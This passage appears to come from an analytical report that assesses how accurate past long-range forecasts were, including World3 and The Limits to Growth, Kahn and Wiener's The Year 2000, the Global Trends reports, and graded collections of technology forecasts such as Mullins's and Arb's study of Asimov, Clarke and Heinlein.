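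With demand growing at 4% a year, a single cut of three quarters in resource use per unit of output stretches the 250-year supply from 61 years to about 95. A cut of 2% every year stretches it to 92 years. If the yearly cut is a little over 4%, total use starts to fall and the supply never runs out. The MIT team replied that nobody could count on such progress continuing forever without costs or delays. Neither side could prove its case from the model, because the modeller has to assume the rate of future progress.

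Hayes raised the related difficulty that the stock of resources in World3 can only go down. This is correct if the stock means everything in the ground, but nobody knows that total, and the reserves companies report often go up as they find new deposits or learn to exploit poor ones. Jørgen Randers, who co-wrote the book, conceded in 2000 that fossil fuels had turned out to be more plentiful than the main run assumed.

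### Thirty years of data

Turner's 2008 study was the first to compare the published 1972 runs with later data in detail. The MIT team had fitted World3 to the years 1900 to 1970, so Turner compared three runs with data from 1970 to 2000, which the model's builders could not have seen. In the standard run, past behavior continued. The "comprehensive technology" run had nearly unlimited resources, 75% recycling and pollution at a quarter of its 1970 rate. The "stabilized world" run added policies such as an average of two children per family.

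Turner measured fit as the root-mean-square gap between model and data, taken at five-year intervals and divided by the average of the data. On this measure, the standard run was within 20% for every variable except the death rate, and it fit the data clearly better than the other two runs. He also compared levels and rates of change in 2000, counting a level within 20% of the data, or a rate of change within 50%, as a good match.

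| Variable | Real-world data | Standard run's level in 2000, compared with data | Slope, compared with data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | UN estimates | 0% | +25% |
| Birth rate | UN estimates | +15% | −15% |
| Death rate | UN estimates | +40% | +70% |
| Resources remaining | Fossil fuels, high and low estimates | −25% to −5% | +80% to +415% |
| Services per person | Electricity use and literacy | −5% to +30% | +25% to +470% |
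| Food per person | Calories supplied | −5% | −30% |
| Industrial output per person | UN production index | +5% | +10% |
| Pollution | Carbon dioxide above 300 parts per million | +15% | +80% |

The predicted levels look impressive for a forecast made three decades earlier. The predicted rates of change are much less accurate, and they matter more for judging where the trends are heading.

The perfect score for population is also partly luck. In 2000 the world had about 22 births and 9 deaths per thousand people. World3's birth rate was 15% too high and its death rate 40% too high, which gives about 25 births and 13 deaths, so its population grew at nearly the same rate as the real one. Turner reported that these errors cancel, but he also argued that a serious flaw in one part of World3 would spread through the model's links and spoil the fit elsewhere. The canceling errors show that this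 doesn't always happen.

The pollution result depends on a small difference in the baseline for carbon dioxide, which stood at about 326 parts per million in 1970 and 370 in 2000. Turner subtracted 300, his figure for 1900, because World3 starts with no pollution in that year, and he found that pollution had multiplied by 2.7 between 1970 and 2000. If he had subtracted 297, the figure a later study used, he would have found that it had multiplied by only about 2.5. The standard run would then have been more than 20% too high and would have failed his test.

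Matching the data better than the other two runs was not very hard either, because both assumed sweeping changes from the 1970s onwards that nobody made. Turner's comparison does show that the world had not switched to either path, but a critic who expected ordinary growth to continue would have predicted that too.

Turner (2014) extended the comparison with another decade of data and again found that the world was closest to the standard run.

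### What a good fit during growth can show

The data up to 2000 could hardly test the causes of the collapse that World3 predicts. In the model, extraction costs barely rise until about half the resources are gone, and Turner estimated that between 76% and 91% of the original fossil fuels remained in 2000. Similarly, pollution had roughly tripled, but in the model it has to reach 40 times its 1970 level before it reduces life expectancy by 10%. A version of World3 with both mechanisms removed would have fitted those thirty years about equally well and would have predicted no collapse from either cause.

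Models other than World3 have this problem too. Suppose three quantities start at 1 and at first grow at about 3% a year. One levels off smoothly towards a ceiling of 20, another towards a ceiling of 40, and the last has no ceiling. After 30 years they stand at 2.29, 2.37 and 2.46, which are too close to distinguish with a test that tolerates errors of 20%. After 150 years they stand at about 17, 28 and 90. Data from the growth phase therefore contain very little information about the ceiling, and even less about whether a crash follows.

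None of the gradings compared World3 with a simple baseline, such as extending the 1970 population trend. The book put the 1970 population at 3.6 billion and its growth at 2.1% a year, or about 76 million people. Adding 76 million every year gives 5.9 billion in 2000, within about 4% of the true figure of about 6.1 billion. Compounding the 2.1% instead gives 6.7 billion, which is 10% too high but still within Turner's limit.

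World3 does better on industry. Industrial output per person grew by 5% a year in the 1960s. At that rate it would have more than quadrupled by 2000, far above what happened, whereas the standard run was only 5% too high. World3 therefore probably beats naive exponential growth. A straight line would also have avoided most of the exponential forecast's error, though, so World3's advantage over more cautious trend lines is unproven.

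### Four scenarios that are hard to tell apart

In *Update to Limits to Growth* (2021), Gaya Herrington tested a newer version of the model, last recalibrated to data from around 1990. She compared data on ten variables with four scenarios: updated versions of Turner's three, and the run with doubled resources. The two variables she added to Turner's were human welfare, measured by the UN's Human Development Index, and the ecological footprint, an estimate of how much land people's consumption requires. She used the same measures of fit and cut-offs as Turner, 20% for levels and 50% for slopes.

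The comprehensive technology scenario was the closest match, or tied for closest, on seven variables. The doubled resources scenario was closest or tied on six, the standard run on four and the stabilized world on three. Two variables were inconclusive. Turner, by contrast, had found that the standard run fitted best. In both leading scenarios, growth stops within about a decade. A collapse follows in the doubled resources scenario, and a moderate decline in the comprehensive technology scenario.

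Herrington acknowledged that this ranking is weak. The scenarios diverge mainly after 2020, and her data ended before then. In the Harvard thesis behind the article, published under the name Branderhorst (2020), she warned that a few more years of data could reverse the result. Her resource data couldn't distinguish the standard run from doubled resources because both had the same curve in her comparison, even though the two scenarios differ only in the size of the resource stock.

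Still, in a summary for the public, the Club of Rome's *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse* (2021), she wrote that she knew of no other model that had forecast so accurately several decades ahead. Her own table gives reasons to doubt this. A slope error of −100% means that a variable was flat in the model while it changed in reality, and anything below −100% means that it moved in the wrong direction. For food per person, the slope errors ranged from −194% to −342%, because it was already falling in all four scenarios while the real supply of calories was still rising. The modelled levels were only 10% to 15% too low, so they passed the 20% test.

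Welfare in the standard run has the same problem, with a level error of only −4% but a slope error of −152%. Slopes provide an early check on the turning points that levels alone do not, and by that check World3 was wrong, at least on timing.

### Refitting the model

Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023) tried to improve World3 in *Recalibration of limits to growth*. They had a computer vary 35 of its parameters one at a time, keep whichever change brought the model closest to recent data, and repeat the search. The model's average error across eight variables, weighted toward those they could measure best, fell 18%, from 0.332 for the standard run to 0.272.

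The refitted model still overshoots and collapses because resources run short, and Nebel and colleagues place the start of the collapse between 2024 and 2030. They summarise the main effect of refitting as higher peaks that come a few years later. That holds for food and population, but industrial output peaks higher and slightly earlier, at about the present, and pollution peaks some 50 years later.

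Some of the fitted values are hard to believe. The fitting raised the share of working-age people in the labour force from 75% to 102%. It also lengthened the delay before pollution has its effect from 20 years to more than a century, and the average life of industrial capital from 2 years to 15. The fit improved greatly for industry and pollution but became slightly worse for food and resources, and the error for human welfare doubled. Starting the search from a different resource stock also led to a different answer. A better match is almost guaranteed when a program can adjust 35 numbers to match eight fairly smooth curves. Values like 102% suggest that the fitting compensated for faults elsewhere in the model.

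Refitting also changes which data can test the model. The 1972 run was a forecast of the years after 1970, so its errors count against it. The 2023 version was fitted to data from those years, so its good fit to them is no evidence of foresight, and only data from after 2023 can test it. Recalibrating is sensible if the aim is the best current model. But if modellers move a peak whenever it fails to arrive and then cite the improved fit as confirmation, no data could ever count against the prediction of collapse. A fair assessment also has to keep comparing the 1972 run with new data.

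Nebel and colleagues consider their model valid only while the curves are rising, because a collapse would change the economic and social relationships that World3 holds constant. This is a major limitation, since the collapse is the part of the forecast that made the book famous.

They did see early signs of a downturn in the data. The Human Development Index had begun to fall after 2019, the UN's education index fell in 2021, and in 2020 the world's death rate rose for the first time since 1964. The obvious explanation is the Covid-19 pandemic, and later data supports it. The death rate fell again, and by 2023 the Human Development Index had passed its pre-pandemic level. World industrial production also kept growing slowly in 2023 and 2024, so the predicted industrial peak had not occurred by then. The forecast has not failed yet, because a decline could still begin before 2030, but the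 signs that seemed to support it in 2023 have mostly disappeared.

Ugo Bardi, a defender of *The Limits to Growth*, would call this complacent. In an essay on the website Resilience, he argued that economists are trained to expect gradual change, whereas real systems can crash without much warning. He is right that a crash could follow a period of gradual change, but World3's match with data from such a period isn't evidence that one will.

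### Separate models and wrong inputs

In 1980, the Council on Environmental Quality and the State Department published *The Global 2000 Report to the President*, the US government's own forecast of the world in the year 2000. It combined projections from separate agencies, each with its own model. The models had few links between them, so farming and energy planners could both count on the same water or capital. The report warned that this probably made its outlook too optimistic.

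Their projections for slow-moving quantities held up well. They expected 6.35 billion people in 2000, about 4% too many, and a carbon dioxide level nearly a third above that of the pre-industrial era, which was almost exactly right. But they also expected food prices to double after inflation, when in fact real prices fell, and 40% of the remaining forests in poorer countries to disappear, which was far too high. So their worst errors were too pessimistic, the opposite of what they had warned about. Leaving out feedback had presumably hidden some shortages, but also the way farmers respond when food becomes scarce and expensive.

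Climate models have a better record, and researchers have found a better way to grade them. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) examined 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2007. Ten matched the warming that followed, within the margins of error. The others could have gone wrong because the modellers fed in the wrong amount of greenhouse gas (an input error) or because the model produced the wrong amount of warming from a given amount of gas (a model error).

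To separate the two, Hausfather and colleagues divided each projection's warming by the change in its forcing, the extra heat that greenhouse gases and other influences add to the climate, and compared the result with the observed ratio. By this test, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. A well-known 1988 projection by the NASA scientist James Hansen had shown too much warming, mainly because its middle scenario assumed people would emit more methane and CFCs, a group of refrigerant gases, than they did. Its physics was sound, since its warming per unit of forcing was about right.

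This way of grading suits climate models because researchers can estimate the forcing separately and because the physics doesn't change when people read the forecast. It is harder to apply to World3, which generates most of its own inputs, and to AI timeline models in which AI speeds up its own development. The 1972 estimate of fossil fuels was an input error. It was too low, and correcting it changes the cause of the collapse in World3 but doesn't prevent it.

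The death rate looks more like a model error. In Turner's comparison, the standard run had nearly the right amount of food per person in 2000 and roughly the right level of services, the main determinants of life expectancy in World3. Yet its death rate was 40% too high. Turner suggested that the model might exaggerate the harm from pollution, but at the levels reached by 2000, pollution reduced life expectancy by only about 0.2%, much too little to explain the gap. The error is more likely in the equations that relate food and medicine to life expectancy, which also determine how many people die when food and medicine run short.

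## Think-tank scenarios: The Year 2000 and its successors

In 1967, five years before *The Limits to Growth*, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, a long book about the world 33 years ahead. Kahn had made his name as a nuclear strategist at RAND and then co-founded the Hudson Institute, a think tank that advised the US Air Force and others. A commission on the year 2000, set up by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, had asked him for a baseline its members could start from. He and Wiener extended trends, adjusted them by judgement and worked out what sort of society would follow, without a simulation like World3.

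### From trends to a "standard world"

In *Toward the Year 2000*, Kahn and Wiener (1967) began with thirteen trends, most of them centuries old, that they expected to last at least until 2000. These included the growth of science, population, cities, literacy, wealth and the power to kill on a large scale. They then divided the century into thirds and asked what a forecaster could have foreseen in 1900 or 1933. They thought no individual or research group would have predicted most of what followed, including two world wars, the Great Depression and the end of the colonial empires.

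Finally, they projected population, output and other quantities into a "surprise-free" future. It continued current trends, corrected for whatever else they thought they knew, and left out major wars, revolutions and depressions. This gave them a "standard world", to which they added eight variations. The variations differed in how much countries cooperated or clashed, and in whether the Communist movement was fading or vigorous.

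Kahn and Wiener did not think the surprise-free future was likely. They said it could have a probability of much less than one in a hundred and still be likelier than any of 999 alternatives (quoted in Muehlhauser 2016, *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*). *AI 2027* has a milder version of this problem, since the year it chose could be the most likely single year and still probably be wrong.

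The society Kahn and Wiener described in *The Year 2000* depended on a chain of economic claims, which Andrioni (2019) traces in *O futuro entre o lazer e a alienação*. Automation raises output per hour, so people can work less without becoming poorer. Work then matters less to them, education and leisure matter more, and some become bored or alienated. Kahn and Wiener also considered whether computers might surpass human intelligence, though they thought computers were more likely to be important tools.

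### Grading the hundred innovations

The easiest part of the book to grade is a list of 100 technical innovations for the last third of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) reported how a panel of eight reviewers with scientific backgrounds had judged them. Each reviewer gave every forecast a mark from 1 to 5:

1. "Bingo", a remarkable prediction that came true
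2. "Okay", a good prediction that came true
3. "Not Yet"
4. "Oops", meaning simply wrong
5. "What?", as in "What were they thinking?"

About 45% of the forecasts counted as accurate, meaning their average mark was 2 or lower. The best marks went to cheap worldwide communication, the widespread use of computers in business, satellite broadcasts to homes, and lasers with many uses. The four worst marks went to short-term human hibernation, long-term human hibernation, cheap missile defence, and the use of nuclear explosives for digging and mining.

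This rule is strict enough to fail a forecast that most of the panel believed had come true. If five reviewers thought an innovation had arrived and gave it a 2, while the other three gave it a 3, the average would be 2.4 and the forecast would fail. The marks also don't measure accuracy alone, since a forecast earns a 1 instead of a 2 for being remarkable.

Andy Hines, who runs a foresight programme at the University of Houston, was surprised by Albright's result, because he had put his own and his colleagues' accuracy at about 67%. So he went through the list himself, trying to be tough, and found that 49% of the innovations had clearly occurred by 2000 and another 25% had come close. He had worked with Albright and already knew the panel's verdict, so his check was not fully independent, but it suggests that the averaging rule was not the only reason for the low score.

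Whether 45% is a poor score depends on how confident Kahn and Wiener were. They wrote that one could find a responsible expert to argue "a great likelihood" for each innovation, and that they themselves would probably agree with 90–95% of these estimates. Muehlhauser took this to mean that they expected 90–95 of the 100 innovations to happen. His main evidence was the book's second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations, which they gave even odds "give or take a factor of five". That implies probabilities between 17% and 83%, so they should have put everything on the first list above 83%.

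If *The Year 2000* gave every item on its first list a 90% chance and 45% came true, its Brier score is 0.45, far worse than the 0.25 it would get by giving every item a 50% chance. The lowest probability Muehlhauser considers for "a great likelihood" is 65%, which would still give a score of 0.29. If the book meant 90% and all of Hines's near misses count as correct, the score improves to 0.22, which beats 0.25, but the forecasts would still be overconfident because only 74% of the innovations would have come true.

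Muehlhauser found no baseline from 1967 to compare the forecasts in *The Year 2000* with, but they ranged in difficulty from "new techniques in adult education," which were almost certain to appear, to months of human hibernation, which would have been astonishing. Kahn and Wiener admitted that they had included the last fifty items partly to show how easy it was to produce such a list.

In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright sorted the forecasts into nine fields: computers and communication, infrastructure and transport, health, materials, defence, aerospace, biotechnology and agriculture, environment, and lifestyle. About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were correct, while no other field did better than about 50%.

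Albright attributed the success in computing to steady improvements and falling costs in the underlying technologies, which were already visible in 1967. Lower costs let more people experiment and find new uses, and revenue from those uses funded further improvements. This is plausible, but Albright explained the result after he knew it, and computing was only one of nine fields. Airliners had also been getting faster for decades by 1967, but their speeds then stopped rising. A steady trend is probably a good reason for confidence, but larger graded collections of technology forecasts test that better than one list does.

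### Output, borders and free time

The New York Review of Books said the list of innovations had only "amusement value" because readers could not tell how Kahn and Wiener had chosen them. It made an exception for their projections of population and economic output. Albright's panel did not grade those projections, but they and several others can be checked against official statistics for 2000.

| Projection for 2000 | Kahn and Wiener | Outcome | Error |
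|---|---|---|---|
| World population | 6.4 billion | About 6.1 billion | 5% too high |
| US population | 320 million | 281 million | 14% too high |
| US output, in 1965 dollars | About $3.6 trillion | About $2.2 trillion | About 65% too high |
| People living between Boston and Washington | Just under 80 million | About 50 million | Nearly 60% too high |
| People living between Santa Barbara and San Diego | 20 million or more | About 20 million | Roughly right |

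*The Year 2000* was most accurate on world population. By its own account, continuing the growth rate of the time would have given 7.2 billion, so the use of judgement removed most of the error. It also forecast 1.3 billion people in China and 1 billion in India, both within about 5% of the actual figures.

Kahn and Wiener's forecast of American output in 2000 was much too high. They projected $3.6 trillion in 1965 dollars, which required growth of 4.8% a year. Actual growth was about 3.3% a year, which raised output from $692 billion in 1965 to about $2.2 trillion in 2000, after inflation. Time's *Can The Millennium Deliver?*, a look back at the commission, reported that the forecast had fallen about $5 trillion short, apparently because Time compared it with output in late-1990s dollars.

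They also gave a range, from under $1.5 trillion to almost $4 trillion, and the outcome fell inside it. They deserve credit for that, although the range was wide, covering annual growth rates from about 2% to about 5%.

Their political projections did worse. Their table of economies in 2000 included four countries that had broken up or merged by then. The Soviet Union had split into fifteen countries, Czechoslovakia had divided in two, Yugoslavia had broken up in a series of wars, and East Germany had joined West Germany. They correctly expected Japan to rise, but their projection excluded 10% annual growth in China, which they listed as a surprise. China's official growth rate averaged close to 10% over the last two decades of the century.

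*The Year 2000* also said that as many as 50 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1990s, according to *The Shape of Tomorrow*, Time's review at publication. Eight had them in 2000. A strict grader can't mark this forecast wrong, because "might" and "as many as" allow any number up to 50, but it would have badly misled a government that planned for 50.

Kahn and Wiener also overestimated how much free time Americans would have. Full-time work in the United States took about 2,000 hours a year in the 1960s, and they calculated that postwar trends would reduce this to between 1,700 and 1,900 by 2000. They projected even fewer hours because they thought people would probably start to take more of the gains from rising productivity as leisure. One projection was 1,600 hours a year, and another, for a "leisure-oriented" society, was 1,100, or 147 days of seven and a half hours.

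Full-time hours did not fall. The encyclopedia article *Shortage of Leisure* reports that the government's main household survey showed a working week of between 42 and 44 hours from 1970 to 2000, with a slight rise. At 43 hours for 48 weeks, that comes to about 2,060 hours a year. The average for all workers, including part-timers, did fall, but Fortune's *The leisure revolution that never came* (2014) put the drop at only about 100 hours between 1972 and 2011. On either measure, the plain trend came closer than the forecast adjusted by judgement, although judgement had improved the population forecast.

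Slower productivity growth explains much of the shortfall in output, since annual growth fell from about 3% in the 1950s and 1960s to under 2% afterwards. It explains only part of the shortfall in leisure. Output per hour still rose by more than 80% between 1965 and 2000, enough in principle for a full-time worker to earn a 1965 income in about 1,100 hours a year. Some workers' pay lagged far behind productivity, but on the whole Americans used the gains to buy more instead of working less. The forecast went wrong in the step from higher productivity to more free time, which depended on what people wanted.

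Kahn and Wiener also forecast hours per worker, so even a correct forecast would have missed the effect of changes in the number of workers per family. Daniel Bell, who chaired the commission, later conceded to Time that it had overlooked the dramatic change in the role of women. In 1999 the President's Council of Economic Advisers found that American parents had 22 fewer hours a week at home than in 1969, mostly because more women had taken paid jobs.

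### The Global Trends reports

The best-known official successor to this kind of work is *Global Trends*, which the US National Intelligence Council has published about every four years since 1997. Each edition looks up to twenty years ahead and draws on many outsiders as well as intelligence staff. Treverton, a former chair of the council, says the 2017 edition involved more than two thousand people.

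There is little evidence on its accuracy. No published study seems to list the claims in each edition and score them all by a fixed rule. The existing assessments are mostly journalism. In *What the Intelligence Community Thought Would Happen in 2015*, for example, Pavgi (2014) looked back at the 2000 edition and answered "sort of" to the question of whether anyone can predict future chaos.

But critics have found some clear failures. The Washington Examiner's *The World of 2030* recalled that the first edition, which looked ahead to 2010, confidently predicted that North Korea would be transformed within fifteen years and that military tension on the peninsula would end. North Korea instead tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006. The same edition predicted that Russia's central government would keep losing authority, shortly before Vladimir Putin began to concentrate power in Moscow. Later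 editions made fewer forecasts this specific, which makes obvious failures less likely but also makes the series harder to learn from.

The edition for 2030 can soon be checked, and some of its claims already show how much the results will depend on wording. According to The Washington Times (2012), it forecast that natural gas would beat renewables as a primary energy source. Gas still supplies more of the world's total energy, including fuel for heating and industry, but renewables produce more of its electricity. The edition also forecast self-driving cars. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities, but most people still drive their own cars.

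Intelligence agencies have known about this problem for decades. *How good is your batting average?* (Marchio, 2016) describes early American attempts to check intelligence estimates against events, and quotes the view that no question was more legitimate or harder to answer.

### The case against grading scenarios

Many scenario planners would object to judging scenarios by their accuracy. Kahn wrote that a scenario "ought not to be used as a predictive device". He compared his work to describing the important horses in a race, either because they were likely to win or because their winning would matter so much, without trying to pick the winner. He said he aimed to stretch the imagination, clarify issues and help people recognise a new crisis when it came. Hines likewise says that forecasts are often meant to provoke thought, and work best as part of a range of alternatives.

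Fred Charles Iklé made a more careful version of this argument in *Toward the Year 2000*. He distinguished predictions that guide a decision from those that entertain or satisfy curiosity. A guiding prediction succeeds if it helps someone choose well, but often nobody can check it, because nobody knows what would have happened after a different choice. Iklé thought forecasters should still be evaluated, and he complained that much writing about the future consisted of random predictions that would not change what anyone did.

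The planners are right to reject accuracy as a test when a set of scenarios describes truly different futures and its authors, like Citrini's researchers, never said which one they expected. But accuracy is only one of the three tests that intelligence agencies use, according to Riehle's *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?* The others are whether the analysis followed professional standards and whether it made a difference to a decision-maker. A planner who rejects the accuracy test should still be able to show that the exercise helped, either by naming a decision that changed or by showing that scenarios widen people's thinking, which researchers can test in experiments.

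A forecast can't be defended as an exercise for the imagination when its authors say how likely it is. Kahn and Wiener wrote that innovation would "almost certainly" occur in the hundred areas they listed, and a general disclaimer elsewhere doesn't make that claim any less of a prediction. Muehlhauser similarly took their disclaimers to apply to the big scenarios but not to the specific predictions they made along the way.

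It also fails when forecasters claim credit for their successes. Mathew Burrows, the main writer of the 2030 edition of *Global Trends*, said that events had vindicated earlier editions' worries about Europe. That may be true, but if events can vindicate a forecast, they can also count against one. *Anthony J. Wiener, Forecaster of the Future, Is Dead at 81* (Martin, 2012) was fairer, crediting Wiener with predicting home computers and pocket phones but also mentioning his predictions of artificial moons and 13-week holidays, which did not come true.

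A set of scenarios without probabilities can still contain an implicit prediction in the assumptions that all the scenarios share. Two of Kahn and Wiener's eight variations included an eroded Communist movement, which was a reasonable hint of what later happened. But Kahn and Wiener assumed in all eight that the ten major powers of 1965, including the Soviet Union, would develop roughly as projected, and that borders among the older nations would hardly change. Someone who had prepared for all eight would therefore still have been unprepared for the Soviet collapse in 1991.

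## Graded collections of expert technology forecasts

*The Year 2000* is only one book, and people still discuss it partly because Kahn was famous. Several researchers have instead each gathered dozens or hundreds of forecasts and graded them all by a single rule. They report success rates from 14% to 89%. For the inventor Ray Kurzweil alone, graders have reported rates from 3% to 94%. Some of this variation reflects differences in skill, but much of it comes from differences in the grading rules.

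### Arriving in the right year

In 2011 a consultancy now called Bryce Space and Technology did a study for the US Defense Department that graded about 300 technology forecasts, and Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues published the results in 2013. Each forecast predicted the year a technology would arrive. The team counted a forecast as a success if it was off by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted year, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 had to come true between 1997 and 2003.

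About 38% of the forecasts looking up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of those looking further did, according to a summary by Kott and Perconti (2018) in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. The drop would be larger if the grading rule didn't allow more error for longer forecasts. A five-year forecast can be off by a year and a half in either direction, and a 20-year forecast by six years.

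Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, later carried out the larger study that Muehlhauser had commissioned. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018) examined 769 forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead, drawn from 16 documents including *The Limits to Growth* and *The Year 2000*. Researchers could establish what had happened for 435 of them, and Mullins left out 12 whose dates were wrong by more than 23 years. Under the same 30% rule, 152 of the remaining 423 forecasts (36%) succeeded.

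This time the horizon seemed to make no difference. But Mullins also calculated how often a random guess would succeed if the event were equally likely to fall in any year of a 59-year span. A ten-year forecast has a window of seven calendar years, so a guess would succeed 12% of the time. A 30-year forecast has a window of 19 years, so a guess would succeed 32% of the time.

| Horizon | Forecasts | Success rate | Success rate of a random guess |
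|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 47 | 34% | 12% |
| 11–20 years | 124 | 34% | 13% to 22%, rising with the horizon |
| More than 20 years | 252 | 37% | 23% to 38%, rising with the horizon |

The ten-year forecasts did nearly three times as well as guessing, while the longest ones did little or no better than chance. The widening window therefore hid a decline in skill as forecasters looked further ahead.

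The two studies still differ on technology. Mullins found that 47 of 128 long-range technology forecasts (37%) had succeeded, compared with 14% in Fye's study. Much of the difference may come from two NASA reports, which supplied 65 forecasts, 34 of them successful. If all of those count as technology forecasts, only 13 of the other 63 (21%) succeeded. NASA was forecasting space technology, a field in which it decided much of what people would build.

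### Which methods and fields did better

In Mullins's study, forecasts that extrapolated numerical trends succeeded 49% of the time. Those based on qualitative trends succeeded 42% of the time, computer models 38%, scenarios 31% and expert opinion 17%. The advantage of numerical trends over scenarios and expert opinion was statistically significant.

The comparison can't show whether the method caused the advantage, because each method's forecasts came from only a few documents, which may also have differed in quality or in the difficulty of their questions. Three documents used numerical trends, and their success rates ranged from 20% for a United Nations report on farming to 68% for one of the NASA reports. Nearly all of the forecasts based on expert opinion came from a single 1964 study.

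Mullins also concluded that every method beat a random guess, but the statistics do not support this. The test assumed that a method was at least as good as guessing and rejected this only if the results were clearly worse. Expert opinion passed even though it scored 17%, below the study's overall figure of 21% for guessing, because a gap that small could have been chance. The 21% was also too low, because it was an average over horizons of 1 to 36 years and the study contained no horizons under ten years. Averaging over 10 to 36 years gives about 25%.

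The results by field are more relevant to forecasts of whole societies. Forecasts about population succeeded 41% of the time, while forecasts about the economy succeeded only 19% of the time (17 of 91), the lowest rate of any field. More than half of the economic forecasts came from scenarios, so the method may partly explain the low rate. The result is still relevant because most detailed forecasts of an AI future contain a lot of economics.

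### Asking a panel of experts

The expert opinion came from RAND's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964), by Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer, which helped make the Delphi method famous. About half of the study's experts came from outside RAND. In a Delphi study, experts answer a questionnaire separately, see a summary of everyone's answers and then revise their own, usually over several rounds. The aim is to pool their knowledge without letting the most senior or talkative person dominate. Japan's government has used the method in repeated national technology surveys since the early 1970s.

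Mullins counted 11 successes among RAND's 61 verified forecasts, or 18%. The errors went in both directions. Among the 58 expert forecasts left after removing outliers, 19 of the events had happened, on average six years earlier than the experts expected. The other 39 still had not happened more than half a century after the study.

Some of the forecast events had already happened when the forecasts were made. The RAND panel expected that by 1984 the military would use a "lightweight, rocket-type personnel armament", but the bazooka had fitted that description since 1942. The researchers suspected that they had misunderstood the panel. The forecast still counts as a failure under the 30% rule, because 1942 is not between 1978 and 1990. The list of excluded outliers includes a 1964 expert forecast with the same dates, marked as a failure by 42 years.

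Another Delphi study scored much higher under an easier rule. In 1981 a panel considered 18 possible developments in mental health care and predicted that nine would occur within 30 years and nine would not. Kott and Perconti report that 13 of the 18 predictions (72%) were right. Coin flips would get half right on average and 13 or more right about 5% of the time, so the result is decent evidence of skill. It can't be meaningfully compared with RAND's 18%, though, because the panel did not have to name a year.

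### Counting what exists by the deadline

Kott and Perconti, of the US Army Research Laboratory, collected 81 forecasts about the weapons and equipment of 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000. The sources were a magazine article, a think-tank report, a scholarly book, the work of an Army planning project and a military adventure novel. Ten senior Army scientists graded the forecasts within their expertise, and each forecast received at least four grades.

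The graders counted a forecast as entirely true if, by 2020, someone in any technologically developed country had tested and qualified a working system, offered one for sale or put one into use, even experimentally. An army didn't need to have bought it in large numbers, because Kott and Perconti reasoned that such purchases often depend on whether a war breaks out, which a technology forecaster shouldn't have to predict. The graders could also give partial credit, such as 0.5 for a forecast that was half true.

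The average score was 0.76. The success rate is 81% if every forecast with a score of at least 0.5 counts as correct, and 89% if a forecast counts as correct whenever it pointed to an area where research had advanced and investment continued. The last measure is close to circular, because an army that funds the research its forecasters recommend will raise the figure whether or not the weapons ever work.

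Timing counted for less in Kott and Perconti's study than in Fye's, so 0.76 does not mean that their forecasters were five times as good, though they describe their result as much higher. A technology that arrived 15 years early counts as a success in their study and as a failure in Fye's. Some of the forecasts were also very easy. One, from 1996, was that a cruise missile would be stealthy, and the US Air Force already had such a missile. The list even includes opposite claims, one of which was likely to get credit, since the novel put an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft while the scholarly book predicted that no air or ground vehicle would have one.

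The differences between fields are more informative, because the same graders used the same rule throughout. Forecasts about gathering, processing or disrupting information averaged 0.87, and those about vehicles, protection and weapons averaged 0.65. Forecasts about sensors scored highest, at 0.95, while those about weapons fired at visible targets scored only 0.50. Albright found a similar pattern in *The Year 2000*, where forecasts about computers and communication were far more accurate than the rest.

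Studies like Kott and Perconti's measure whether the predicted technologies appeared, but not whether the forecasters missed any that did. Kott and Perconti consider this limitation more serious than any problem with the grading. A forecaster who correctly predicts ten minor gadgets but misses the internet gets a perfect score. Leaving out a technology that important would ruin a description of a whole society, because so many of the other claims in the description would depend on that technology.

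Both collections also leave out the links between forecasts. Mullins excluded forecasts like "because of X, Y will happen" as unverifiable. When an author wrote that a weapon would be available if research in some area went well, Kott and Perconti recorded only that it would be available. Their results show how single claims turn out, but a detailed forecast needs many claims to come true together.

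### Are futurists' records "fine"?

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in human history. Sceptics replied that people have always been bad at predicting the distant future. So Karnofsky paid Arb Research, a small research consultancy, to grade past predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, often called the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction. He chose them because they were famous for entertaining readers rather than for making accurate predictions.

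Arb's researchers searched about a third of the three men's nonfiction and none of their fiction. They marked each prediction as right, wrong or ambiguous, and rated its difficulty from 1 (already generally known at the time) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on). In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky reported the results for predictions looking at least 30 years ahead and left the ambiguous ones out of his success rates.

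| Author | All predictions | Technology only | Difficult (4 or 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 of 52 (44%) | 11 of 15 (73%) | 10 of 21 (48%) |
| Clarke | 129 of 277 (47%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 14 of 24 (58%) |
| Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32%) | 14 of 34 (41%) | 1 of 17 (6%) |

Asimov impressed Karnofsky most. In 1964, Asimov predicted that by 2014 people would use the screens of their phones to study documents and read passages from books. But he also thought ground vehicles would increasingly travel a foot or two above the road. Clarke had a similar success rate, but his predictions were less striking. Heinlein did badly. Karnofsky thought the three could be called "mediocre" but not "hopeless". He argued that if forecasts about AI were as good as Asimov's, we should take them seriously.

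He admitted that there was no clear benchmark for a good score, so a lot depends on the difficulty ratings. Arb's scorers made these ratings decades after the predictions, when it is hard to judge how surprising each one would have seemed at the time. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually assigned them the average time horizon of the same author's dated predictions. Counting the 69 ambiguous predictions as misses would lower Asimov's overall rate to 35%, Clarke's to 40% and Heinlein's to 28%.

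Graders can disagree even when they use the same scoring system. Jonny Spicer, of the forecasting organisation Sage, had an AI model use Arb's system to grade an Asimov article that Arb had already covered. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, he found ten predictions that matched Arb's, and the model gave seven of them the same score as Arb. He had already adjusted the model's instructions to bring its scores closer to Arb's, because it had tended to grade more harshly.

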